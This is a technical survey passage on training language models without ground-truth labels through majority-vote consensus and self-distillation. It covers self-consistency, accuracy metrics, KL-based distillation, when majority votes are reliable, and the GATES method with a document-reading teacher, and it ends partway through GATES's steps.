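# Self-distillation without ground-truth labels: how a language model can learn from its own consensus

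## The setting: a model, unlabelled questions and no grader

A language model usually gets better at reasoning by practising on questions that come with a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. People write reference answers, a program runs the model's code against tests, or a stronger model supplies worked solutions to imitate. Self-distillation without ground-truth labels is a family of training methods for when none of these is available. The trainer has only a model and a list of questions, so any signal for how to change the model must come from the model's own outputs. The methods get this signal by sampling many answers to each question and measuring how much they agree.

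According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labelled data and reliable checking programs may both be missing in new or specialised domains. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, argue that labelling at scale becomes impractical as tasks grow more complex and more numerous. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, point out that copying a stronger model is not an option for a laboratory that wants to surpass the best existing ones. In the extreme case, no available person can grade the question, so spending more on annotators would not help. Label-free training would matter most there, but researchers would struggle to tell whether it had worked, so experiments tend to simulate the shortage of labels. For example, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged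 Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, train on mathematics and science questions with known answers, but keep those answers out of training and use them only for scoring.

Learning from consensus risks being circular, because agreement among the model's answers does not distinguish an error it makes consistently from a correct answer. *UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a comparative study of self-distillation methods, notes that training on self-derived supervision can consolidate useful abilities but can also amplify errors. The outcome depends on how often the agreed answer is right and on how the training uses it.

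### Eight rollouts and a vote

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model for a question, including its reasoning. The model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, so two rollouts for the same question can contain different reasoning and reach different answers. For example, of eight rollouts for an arithmetic question, five might end in the answer 12, two might end in 14, and one might hit the length limit mid-calculation and give no answer.

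Before anyone can count answers, a program has to find them. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took the first number after the words "The answer is". Newer experiments usually ask for the final answer inside a marked box and compare the boxed expressions with a mathematics library, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. Given the extracted answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, the majority answer is

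$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

that is, the answer that occurs most often, even if fewer than half of the rollouts give it. Here the counts are 5 and 2, and the majority answer is 12.

The vote share is the fraction of rollouts that give the majority answer, here 5/8, or 0.625. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides by all sampled rollouts, so a truncated one lowers the share. Dividing by only the seven that finished would give 5/7, or 0.714, and the question would then pass a 70% agreement threshold.

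Wang and colleagues proposed the vote, under the name self-consistency, as a way of answering questions without any training. They reasoned that a hard problem can be solved in many ways that all give its one correct answer, while faulty solutions are less likely to agree. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters got 56.5% right when it always chose the most probable next token. Sampling 40 rollouts and returning the majority answer raised that to 74.4%. More elaborate ways of counting the votes did no better. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that rollout, adjusted for length, produced 74.1%, because those probabilities hardly differed between correct and incorrect rollouts.

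The method requires answers from a fixed set, so that matching answers can be counted. The model must also already be able to do the task to some extent. Voting raised the accuracy of the much weaker UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K and from 50.4% to 50.5% on a task about tracking coin flips.

Self-consistency stops once it has returned an answer. If the trainer then treats that answer, 12, as correct and updates the model to match it, 12 becomes a pseudo-label. A gold label is a correct answer supplied from outside the model.

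### Measuring accuracy: pass@1, maj@k and pass@k

Three measures of accuracy recur in the experiments, and all need gold labels. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled rollout. Researchers estimate it by averaging over several rollouts per question, so papers often report it under names such as avg@32. Maj@k is the accuracy of the majority answer among k rollouts. Pass@k is the share of questions that at least one of k rollouts solves. It became common in code generation, where *PythonSaga* (2024) defines a problem as solved if at least one of k programs passes every test.

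Computing pass@k takes a little care. If c of n rollouts are correct, the natural guess $1-(1-c/n)^k$ comes out too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) replaces it with an unbiased estimate, based on the chance that k rollouts drawn without replacement are all wrong:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

With five correct rollouts out of eight and k = 2, the natural guess gives 0.859 and the unbiased estimate 0.893.

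Applied to the eight rollouts above, the measures depend entirely on what the gold label happens to be:

| If the gold label is | Vote share | pass@1 | pass@2 | maj@8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.893 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.464 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 0.625 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A label-free method can compute only the vote share column, which is the same in every row. In the top row, the favourable case, a single rollout fails three times in eight while the vote succeeds, so training could in principle raise the single rollout's accuracy to that of the vote. Gkountouras and colleagues chose small instruction-tuned models for their experiments because these have a wide gap between pass@1 and majority accuracy. In the middle row, the same training would stop the model from giving the correct answer, which it sometimes finds.

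### Distillation and the KL divergence

A pseudo-label only marks a rollout of perhaps thousands of tokens as agreeing or disagreeing with the consensus, without showing where a disagreeing one went wrong. Distillation provides much more information. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher, by matching the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible next tokens. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) shows how much a teacher's distributions can help. A speech recogniser trained on 3% of the data with ordinary labels reached 44.5% accuracy on test frames. Trained on the same 3%, but with the distributions of a model trained on all the data as its targets, it reached 57.0%, compared with 58.9% for ordinary training on all the data.

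Matching distributions requires a measure of how far apart they are. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}.$$

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under P. Suppose that at one point in a rollout the next token is either a plus or a minus sign. The teacher gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the student 0.5 and 0.5. With natural logarithms,

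$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student}) = 0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368.$$

Swapping the two gives 0.511, so the direction matters. In distillation, the version with the teacher first is called the forward KL and the other the reverse KL. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues explain in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) that forward KL makes the student cover everything the teacher might write, while reverse KL concentrates it on the teacher's most likely tokens, which makes its output somewhat less varied. They found that the better choice depended on the task. Either version can grow without limit, so several of the label-free methods instead use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average and then averages the two results. It can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, and in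 the example it is about 0.10.

It also matters whose text the student trains on. In off-policy training the teacher writes and the student imitates. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the student later has to continue its own text, so one early slip puts it in a position that never occurred in training, and further errors follow. In on-policy training the student writes the rollout, and the teacher only supplies its next-token distribution at each position. A rollout that ends in 14 is then useful, because the teacher's distributions can show where the calculation went wrong. Agarwal and colleagues tested on-policy distillation on T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. They found that it improved the students 2.1 times as much as the standard methods on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

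In self-distillation, the teacher and the student are the same model. If they also have the same prompt, their distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero and the student learns nothing. The teacher therefore needs an advantage, usually privileged context, which is extra text in its prompt that is not in the student's.

### From pseudo-labels to self-distillation

The idea of training a network on its own guesses is older than large language models. Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained an image classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the class with the highest predicted probability as the label for each unlabelled image. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) credits this as the first use of the technique in deep learning for vision. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, the method reduced the error on the MNIST test set from 21.89%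 to 16.15%. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and increased it gradually, because early guesses are poor. He also showed that the method amounts to penalising uncertain predictions. In that respect it was already a form of sharpening, which means moving probability towards answers the model already favours.

Sharpening does harm when the favoured answer is wrong. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this failure confirmation bias. The network fits its own incorrect pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them and becomes harder to correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, naive pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images gave an error of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion, made the network less confident and cut the error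 to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, blending still left an error of 32.10%, so Arazo and colleagues also required a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every training batch. That is impossible without labels, so confirmation bias is harder to counter in the language-model setting than in the semi-supervised setting where it first drew attention.

Work on language models introduced voting. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) sampled 32 rollouts per question from PaLM, kept those that reached the majority answer and fine-tuned the model on them. Accuracy on GSM8K, with voting both before and after training, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. Apart from a few worked examples that people had written for the prompt, the training used no outside answers.

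Self-distillation with privileged context arrived from another direction, in three papers of January 2026. All three train on-policy, and all three give the teacher something from outside:

- OPSD (on-policy self-distillation), by Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, puts the gold solution in the teacher's prompt.
- SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation), by Hübotter and colleagues, uses feedback on the student's attempt, such as a runtime error, or a successful rollout for the same question.
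- SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning), by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, uses an expert's demonstration.

OPSD shows the mechanics most plainly. The student's prompt might ask for the derivative of $3x^2 + 2x - 5$ at $x = 2$. The teacher's prompt contains the same question, a reference solution that arrives at 14, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student writes a rollout $\hat{y}$. The teacher writes nothing; one pass over the student's text yields its distribution at every token. Training then minimises

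$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|} \sum_{n=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<n}) \,\big\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<n})\big)\right],$$

where x is the question, $y^*$ the gold solution, $\hat{y}_{<n}$ the rollout up to position n, and D a divergence such as KL. Only the student's side of the comparison changes the weights. Zhao and colleagues also had to cap the contribution of single vocabulary entries, because differences of style otherwise outweighed differences in the mathematics.

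Shenfeld and colleagues tested such a teacher on ToolAlpaca, where the model has to pick the correct call to a software tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the examples unaided and all of them with the matching demonstration in its prompt. They also read 50 of its reasoning traces by hand and found the steps sound, so the teacher was doing more than copying the final call. On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of GRPO. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement learning method that scores each rollout as a whole and gives every token in it the same credit.

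Other groups have had less success with these methods, even with correct solutions in the prompt. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OPSD on mathematics and coding with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and found gains only under narrow conditions. Under other conditions, answers grew longer with no benefit, or performance declined steadily or collapsed. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, OPSD raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over six benchmarks by 0.3 points, and SDFT raised it by 2.2. Label-free methods therefore build on a technique that is already fragile, and they do so without the correct solution.

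He, Kaur and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Distillation Zero* that OPSD, SDPO and SDFT need no external teacher but still need demonstrations much better than the model's typical response. Even when SDPO takes its demonstration from the model's own rollouts, something outside the model has to confirm that the rollout succeeded. Label-free methods rely on agreement between rollouts instead. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), by Zuo and colleagues, rewards each rollout that gives the majority answer. GATES, by Stein, Huang and Goldstein (2026), lets the teacher read a source document and skips questions on which too few of the teacher's rollouts agree. CANON, by Gkountouras and colleagues, shows the teacher a full rollout that reached the majority answer. U-OPSD, by Li, Wang and colleagues, does the same but trains the student only on the rollouts that disagreed. If five of eight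 rollouts answer 12, all four methods can train the model towards 12, whether or not it is right.

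## When a majority answer is likely to be right

Before training a model on its majority answers, a trainer needs to know how often those answers are right on the training questions and how much more accurate they are than single rollouts. The model will learn errors if the majority answers are usually wrong, and it will learn little if they are no more accurate than single rollouts.

### When voting helps

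Suppose that a model's rollouts for a question are independent and that each gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$. As the number of rollouts grows, the share of votes for each answer approaches its probability, so the majority answer becomes the one with the largest $p_a$. If $a^*$ is the correct answer, a large enough vote is almost certain to be right whenever

$$p_{a^*} > \max_{a \neq a^*} p_a.$$

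A majority vote is right when the correct answer is the most common one, even if fewer than half of the rollouts reach it. For example, a model might answer correctly in 30% of rollouts and split the rest evenly among fourteen wrong answers, with 5% for each. A single rollout then usually fails, but a large vote almost always succeeds. If 40% of the rollouts give the same wrong answer instead, a large vote almost always fails, even though a single rollout is still right 30% of the time.

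With two possible answers, there is only one way to be wrong, so the correct answer needs more than half of the probability to win the vote. Multiple-choice questions fall between this case and open-ended questions. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and people who write hard exams choose wrong options that look plausible.

### Systematic error and chance

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two reasons why a vote can be wrong. It does so for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of rollouts, which rules out ties. The population majority is the answer that would win with unlimited rollouts. Let $B$ be 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let $V$ be the probability that a vote of $N$ rollouts comes out differently from the population majority. The probability that the vote is wrong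 is then

$$U = B + (1 - 2B)\,V.$$

If the population majority is right, this reduces to $U = V$, and chance is the only source of error. If it is wrong, $U = 1 - V$, and the vote is right only when chance overturns the majority. Chance matters less as the number of rollouts grows. If a single rollout is correct with probability $\rho$, then

$$V \leq \exp\!\left(-2N\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right).$$

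The exact probabilities for two answers follow from the binomial distribution:

| Accuracy of one rollout | Vote of 9 | Vote of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 40% | 27% | 12% |
| 20% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Voting lowers the accuracy of the 40% model by exactly as much as it raises that of the 60% model. The bound is loose when accuracy is this close to one half. At 60% accuracy and 33 rollouts, it allows an error rate of up to 52%, while the true rate is 12%. It still shows that halving the distance from one half quadruples the number of rollouts needed to keep the bound the same. When there are more than two possible answers, a similar bound holds for each wrong answer $b$, with exponent $-N(p_{a^*}-p_b)^2/2$. The correct answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer then matters most.

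Let $\alpha$ be the share of questions in a set whose population majority is wrong. If every question's $\rho$ is at least $\gamma$ away from one half, the vote's error rate over the set lies within $e^{-2N\gamma^2}$ of $\alpha$. Extra rollouts therefore bring the error rate close to $\alpha$ but not meaningfully below it. In the same paper, a small Qwen mathematics model was trained on 83 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, with votes of 16, 32 and 64 rollouts. Larger votes made the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fluctuate less from step to step, as the formula predicts.

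Averages can hide these opposite effects. If a model is 60% accurate on half of its questions and 40% accurate on the other half, voting changes its accuracy on every question but leaves the average at 50%. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote of 64 rollouts raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9%, but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, the average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but accuracy fell on 65.7% of the questions. These percentages of questions overstate the harm, because they count a fall from 5% to zero the same as the largest loss, 47 points. The vote's low accuracy is more worrying for training, because at 36.9%, nearly two thirds of the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

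### Errors that agreement cannot reveal

Extra rollouts improve the estimate of how often the model gives each answer, but they add no information about which answer is right. Suppose the model answers 12 in 90% of rollouts and 14 in the rest on two questions, and the correct answer is 12 for the first question and 14 for the second. The votes are the same, so any rule that uses only the votes has to accept both pseudo-labels or reject both. For this reason, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* treats a wrong population majority as generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

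In some fields, unanimous answers are often wrong. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each medical question, mainly from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, which uses questions from the United States medical licensing exam, the eight answers were unanimous on 746 questions and wrong on 100 of those. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. To tell correct unanimous answers from wrong ones, they searched medical documents for evidence against each answer and asked the model again with that evidence in its prompt. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. The test can therefore help identify wrong answers, but it leaves most of them unchanged and requires documents from outside the model.

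Asking a second model may not help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. On 15 of them, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on 10 of those 15 they chose the same wrong option. They would have matched by chance about 31% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that models from different companies share some misconceptions.

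Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when the answers influence one another. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a model analysed each medical question separately and voted, then read a shared summary of the analyses and voted again. On MedQA, unanimous second votes were right 81–94% of the time when the first votes had also been unanimous, but only 58–63% of the time when the first votes had split two to one. When only the dissenting copy was right at first, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases.

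Rollouts are sampled independently, but training on their consensus can still make them agree more without making them more accurate. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports a run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on problems from the AIME, a harder competition than the AMC. The average share of votes for the majority answer rose towards 1, while almost all of the pseudo-labels stayed wrong. A check of the consensus should therefore use rollouts from before training.

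### Where consensus training gained and lost

Gkountouras and colleagues examined how CANON's effect on each question depended on the model's consensus beforehand. They pooled twelve training runs on three models, which gave 1,493 observations. Each observation is one question for one model, so the same question can appear up to three times. They called a majority confident if its vote share over 32 rollouts was at least 0.5.

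| Majority answer before training | Observations | Change in pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, vote share below 0.5 | 239 | +21.5 |
| Right, vote share 0.5 or more | 875 | +4.3 |
| Wrong, vote share below 0.5 | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, vote share 0.5 or more | 41 | −3.0 |

The first row contains 16% of the observations and about half of the total gain. On these questions, the model already gave the right answer more often than any other, but a single rollout was usually wrong. Where the majority was right and confident, most rollouts were already correct, so there was less to gain. The model improved slightly on questions with a weak, wrong majority, perhaps because training on other questions carried over.

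Of the 916 confident majorities in the table, 95.5% were right, compared with 41.4% of the 577 others. Training did harm in the 41 cases where the majority was confident but wrong. The method's good average result depends on such cases being rare. With many more of them, the same training could have lowered accuracy overall.

A trainer without labels cannot sort questions into these four groups, but can sort them by vote share. Pass@1 rose most on questions with a vote share between 0.2 and 0.8, with gains of 17.6, 16.0 and 15.6 points in the three bands of that range. It rose by 8.0 points on questions below 0.2 and by only 1.0 point on those above 0.8, which made up about half of the observations. A very low share does not always mean that the rollouts gave many different answers, because rollouts that hit the length limit also lower it.

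Li and colleagues ran a smaller check of U-OPSD's pseudo-labels. They drew eight rollouts for each of 64 mathematics training questions and kept the majority answer as a pseudo-label if its vote share was at least 0.5. This produced pseudo-labels for 94.0% of the questions, and 86.7% of the pseudo-labels matched the gold label. With only about 60 pseudo-labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 93%. The 86.7% figure may also overstate the accuracy of the labels that U-OPSD learns from, because unanimous questions have no disagreeing rollouts to train on, and labels from split votes are probably wrong more often.

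### Vote share and accuracy outside mathematics

A vote share would be most useful if a trainer could read it as a probability, which requires the vote to be calibrated. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) defines this condition exactly. For example, among all four-option questions on which the votes split 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the leading option must be correct on 60%, the next on 20%, and the last two on 10% each. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) lists built-in calibration among the main advantages of voting, but its short-answer tests use competition mathematics and trivia. On hard science questions, the link between vote share and accuracy is much weaker.

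In the largest test, by Ding, 53 participants in a graduate course each drew 50 samples per question from models of the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 samples in all. Ding computed the rank correlation between the majority answer's vote share and whether that answer was right. It was positive for every model and benchmark, but never above 0.59. For GPT-4.1-mini it was 0.52 to 0.59 on AIME problems and 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA. The mathematics of voting suggests a reason for the difference. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so unrelated errors rarely produce the same answer, whereas errors on GPQA's four-option questions often do.

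The larger GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1-mini but was no more accurate on GPQA, and its correlation there was only 0.20. In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed, but 48% of those majority answers were wrong. Participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the questions the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them.

Some of the agreement in these tests came from the position of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, though the confidence intervals overlap. The majority settled on the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions. Shuffling the options between rollouts is a simple precaution, because a bias toward one letter then produces answers that differ in content.

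Bahuguna grouped the GPQA questions by the majority answer's vote share. For Qwen2.5-7B, the majority was right on 33.9% of questions with a share below 0.5, 27.7% of those between 0.5 and 0.75, and 52.5% of those above 0.75. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 30.4%, 33.3% and 28.6%, so its strongest majorities were the least accurate. This result is less surprising given that Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Bahuguna could not explain why agreement is an unreliable guide to accuracy here.

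The table compares how often a confident majority was right in each of these experiments.

| Source | Questions and model | Required agreement | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gkountouras and colleagues | Mathematics and science, three models | 50% of 32 | 95.5% |
| Li and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen3 | 50% of 8 | 86.7% |
| Wang, Wang and Yang | MedQA, Qwen3-8B | 8 of 8 | 86.6% |
| Ding | GPQA, GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning | 80% of 50 | 72% |
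| Ding | GPQA, GPT-4.1 | 80% of 50 | 52% |
| Bahuguna | GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 75% of 64 | 52.5% |
| Bahuguna | GPQA, Llama-3-8B | 75% of 64 | 28.6% |
| Wang, Wang and Yang | Expert-level medicine, Qwen3-8B | 8 of 8 | 21.0% |

No vote share guarantees a given accuracy. A threshold of one half gave good labels in mathematics, but even unanimous answers were mostly wrong on the hardest medical questions. The rows also differ in models, prompts and thresholds, so they do not isolate the effect of the subject.

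### Deciding whether to train

Gkountouras and colleagues recommend CANON when majority-vote accuracy (maj@k) is well above single-answer accuracy (pass@1). Their results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 fit this rule. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems that the model already handles well.

| Benchmark | pass@1 | maj@32 | Gap | Gain in pass@1 from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
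| AIME 2025 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 13.2 | 5.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 66.0 | 83.1 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.9 | 62.1 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 | 56.7 | 24.2 | 12.1 |

Across the five benchmarks, the gain rises with the gap and amounts to between 30% and 61% of it. Five benchmarks and one model are not much evidence for a general law, but one would expect this pattern from a method that trains a model to match the vote in a single rollout. The gap also varies between models on the same questions. Nguyen and colleagues compared single answers with votes of five on MedQA and found gaps of 4.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.4 for Qwen3-32B and 0.8 for Llama-3.3-70B. Under the rule, there is little reason to train Llama-3.3-70B on such questions.

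A tight length limit can widen the gap between pass@1 and majority-vote accuracy, because a rollout that runs out of space counts as wrong for pass@1 but casts no vote. Gkountouras and colleagues allowed 4,608 tokens and measured 32.5% on AIME 2024. Li and colleagues tested the same model with up to 38,000 tokens and measured 66.7%. Training with U-OPSD then added 2.2 points, compared with 12.1 for CANON. The experiments also differ in method and sampling settings, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Trainers should still measure the gap at the length limit the model will have in use, because a higher limit might provide part of the apparent improvement without any training.

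Measuring the gap takes a small set of questions with gold labels. For each of $n$ questions, the trainer draws $N$ rollouts and records whether the majority answer $\hat{a}_i$ equals the gold label $a_i^*$ and how many rollouts, $c_i$, are correct. The estimated gap is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i^*] - \frac{c_i}{N}\right).$$

The margin of error depends on the standard deviation of the individual differences and the number of questions. If the standard deviation is 0.3, for example, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way with 100 questions and about 11 with 30. A hundred labels would then be enough to confirm a 17-point gap like the one on AMC, but not a 6-point gap like the one on MATH500.

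The trainer should keep every extracted answer, not just a record of which rollouts were correct. If three of eight rollouts are correct, the majority vote is right if the other five answers all differ, but wrong if they are all the same. As *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out, correctness records are enough to compute pass@k but give only bounds on the vote's accuracy.

The labelled questions also have to resemble the unlabelled ones. Bahuguna began with 47 GPQA questions that turned out to be easier than the rest. The published averages imply that voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on those 47 from about 42% to 53%. On the remaining 151 questions, accuracy was 31.8% with or without voting. A trainer who had labelled only the first 47 would have seen a gain from voting that was absent from the other three quarters of the benchmark.

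Vote shares can be computed without labels, and they limit how much more accurate the majority vote can be than a single rollout. If a question's majority answer is right, the vote beats the average rollout by one minus the vote share, and if it is wrong, the vote gains nothing. The average gap therefore cannot exceed one minus the average vote share. On AMC, CANON's base model had an average vote share of 0.68, so the gap could be at most 32 points. Measured with labels, it was 17 points. With an average share of 0.97, the gap could be at most 3 points, and a trainer could decide against self-distillation without labelling anything.

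A low average vote share doesn't show whether voting improves accuracy. When five of eight rollouts agree, voting raises accuracy on that question by 37.5 points if the majority is right, but lowers it by 37.5 points if the other three rollouts all had the correct answer. Vote shares indicate how easily a fresh set of rollouts would produce a different majority, and PC-Dr.DPO, a variant of TTRL, uses them only for that purpose. Gkountouras and colleagues suggest using them as a label-free substitute for measuring the gap. That is reasonable for competition mathematics, where confident majorities have mostly been right and many questions with shares between 0.2 and 0.8 would be a good sign. On questions like those in GPQA, the same shares could come from a model whose majority is wrong half the time, which the trainer could not detect without labels.

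## Training on a teacher that can read a source document

If consensus is too often wrong, or barely better than a single rollout, a trainer can try to improve the answers before counting them. GATES, by Stein and colleagues, does this by putting a relevant document in the teacher's prompt. When enough of the teacher's answers agree, the model learns to produce the same reasoning without the document.

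### Why a model cannot learn by matching itself

Suppose that teacher and student have the same weights and the same prompt. At one position in a rollout, let $p_v$ be the probability that the student gives to token $v$, and $q_v$ the teacher's. The student computes its probabilities from one score per token, called a logit and written $\ell_v$. The gradient of the divergence with respect to these logits determines how a training step changes them. *STEPS* (2026) gives it for both directions of the KL divergence. For the forward KL, the gradient for a token is the student's probability minus the teacher's, $p_v - q_v$. For the reverse KL, it is

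$$p_v\left(\ln\frac{p_v}{q_v} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)\right).$$

When $p$ and $q$ are equal, both expressions are zero for every token, so the weights do not change. If the teacher gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.5, the plus sign's forward-KL gradient is −0.4. Training moves against the gradient, so the student becomes more likely to produce the plus sign.

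Fine-tuning on the model's own rollouts without selecting among them does no better. Training on a rollout makes its tokens more likely, but the model samples each token in proportion to its probability, so the updates cancel on average and leave only noise.

A teacher can differ from its student even without extra information. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, let the teacher reason at length while the student answered directly. Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.8 points on held-out problems even when the teacher saw no reference solution. With a polished solution the gain was 3.1 points, but the extra 1.3 points were not statistically significant after correcting for testing six kinds of reference. A gain from self-distillation is therefore weak evidence that the privileged context caused it. In GATES, the teacher and student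 prompts at least differ only in the document and an instruction not to mention it.

### What privileged information can pass on

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review, traces the idea of a better-informed teacher to *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009). The 2009 paper introduced learning using privileged information, which is information about the training examples that won't be available when the trained system is in use. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides based on that paper, gives the example of predicting a treatment's outcome after a year from a patient's current symptoms. Records of past patients also show how the symptoms developed over three months, which nobody can know about a new patient. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and Vapnik, 2015) later combined this approach and distillation in one framework.

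In the classical setting, the teacher supplies correct labels along with the extra information. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015), for instance, describes a teacher who gives the student the classification of each example and an explanation of it. GATES has the extra information but no correct labels.

There is also a limit to what a student can learn from a perfectly accurate teacher. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, consider a student that sees $z$, the question and the text so far, but not the privileged context $R$. Under forward KL, its best possible distribution is the teacher's average over the contexts that could accompany $z$:

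$$p^\star(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R \mid z}\big[q(\cdot \mid z, R)\big].$$

The remaining loss equals the conditional mutual information between $R$ and the teacher's next token, which measures how much the hidden context still reveals about that token. Suppose a question fits two equally common documents, and the teacher answers 12 with one and 14 with the other. The best student gives each answer a probability of one half, so its loss at that point is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If every training question has its own document, the student can memorise the answers instead, but that does not help with new questions.

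*PAST* (2026) constructs an extreme case. The task is to write $T$ binary digits that are all the same. The student picks each digit at random and succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's rollout in advance, writes that digit at every position, and always succeeds. In the student's rollouts, however, the last digit is independent of the earlier ones. Averaged over the last digit's two possible values, the teacher gives 0 and 1 probability one half each, just as the student does, so the student learns nothing.

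The result changes if the teacher writes the training text. Each text is then one digit repeated, so the student can learn to pick the first digit at random and repeat it, which always succeeds. Reasoning that a teacher writes with access to a source document can help in the same way, because an early step may contain enough information for the student to work out the later ones.

### GATES step by step

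GATES uses the current model as both teacher and student, so the teacher changes during training. Each training step processes 32 questions as follows:

1. The model writes eight teacher rollouts per question with the document in the prompt, and eight student rollouts without it.
2. A program extracts the teacher's final answers and finds the majority answer. If fewer than four of the eight rollouts give it, GATES skips the question.
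3. On the remaining questions, it discards teacher rollouts that give a minority answer, have no readable answer or mention the document.
4. The student learns from the teacher rollouts that are left and, with a much smaller weight, from the teacher's assessment of its own rollouts.

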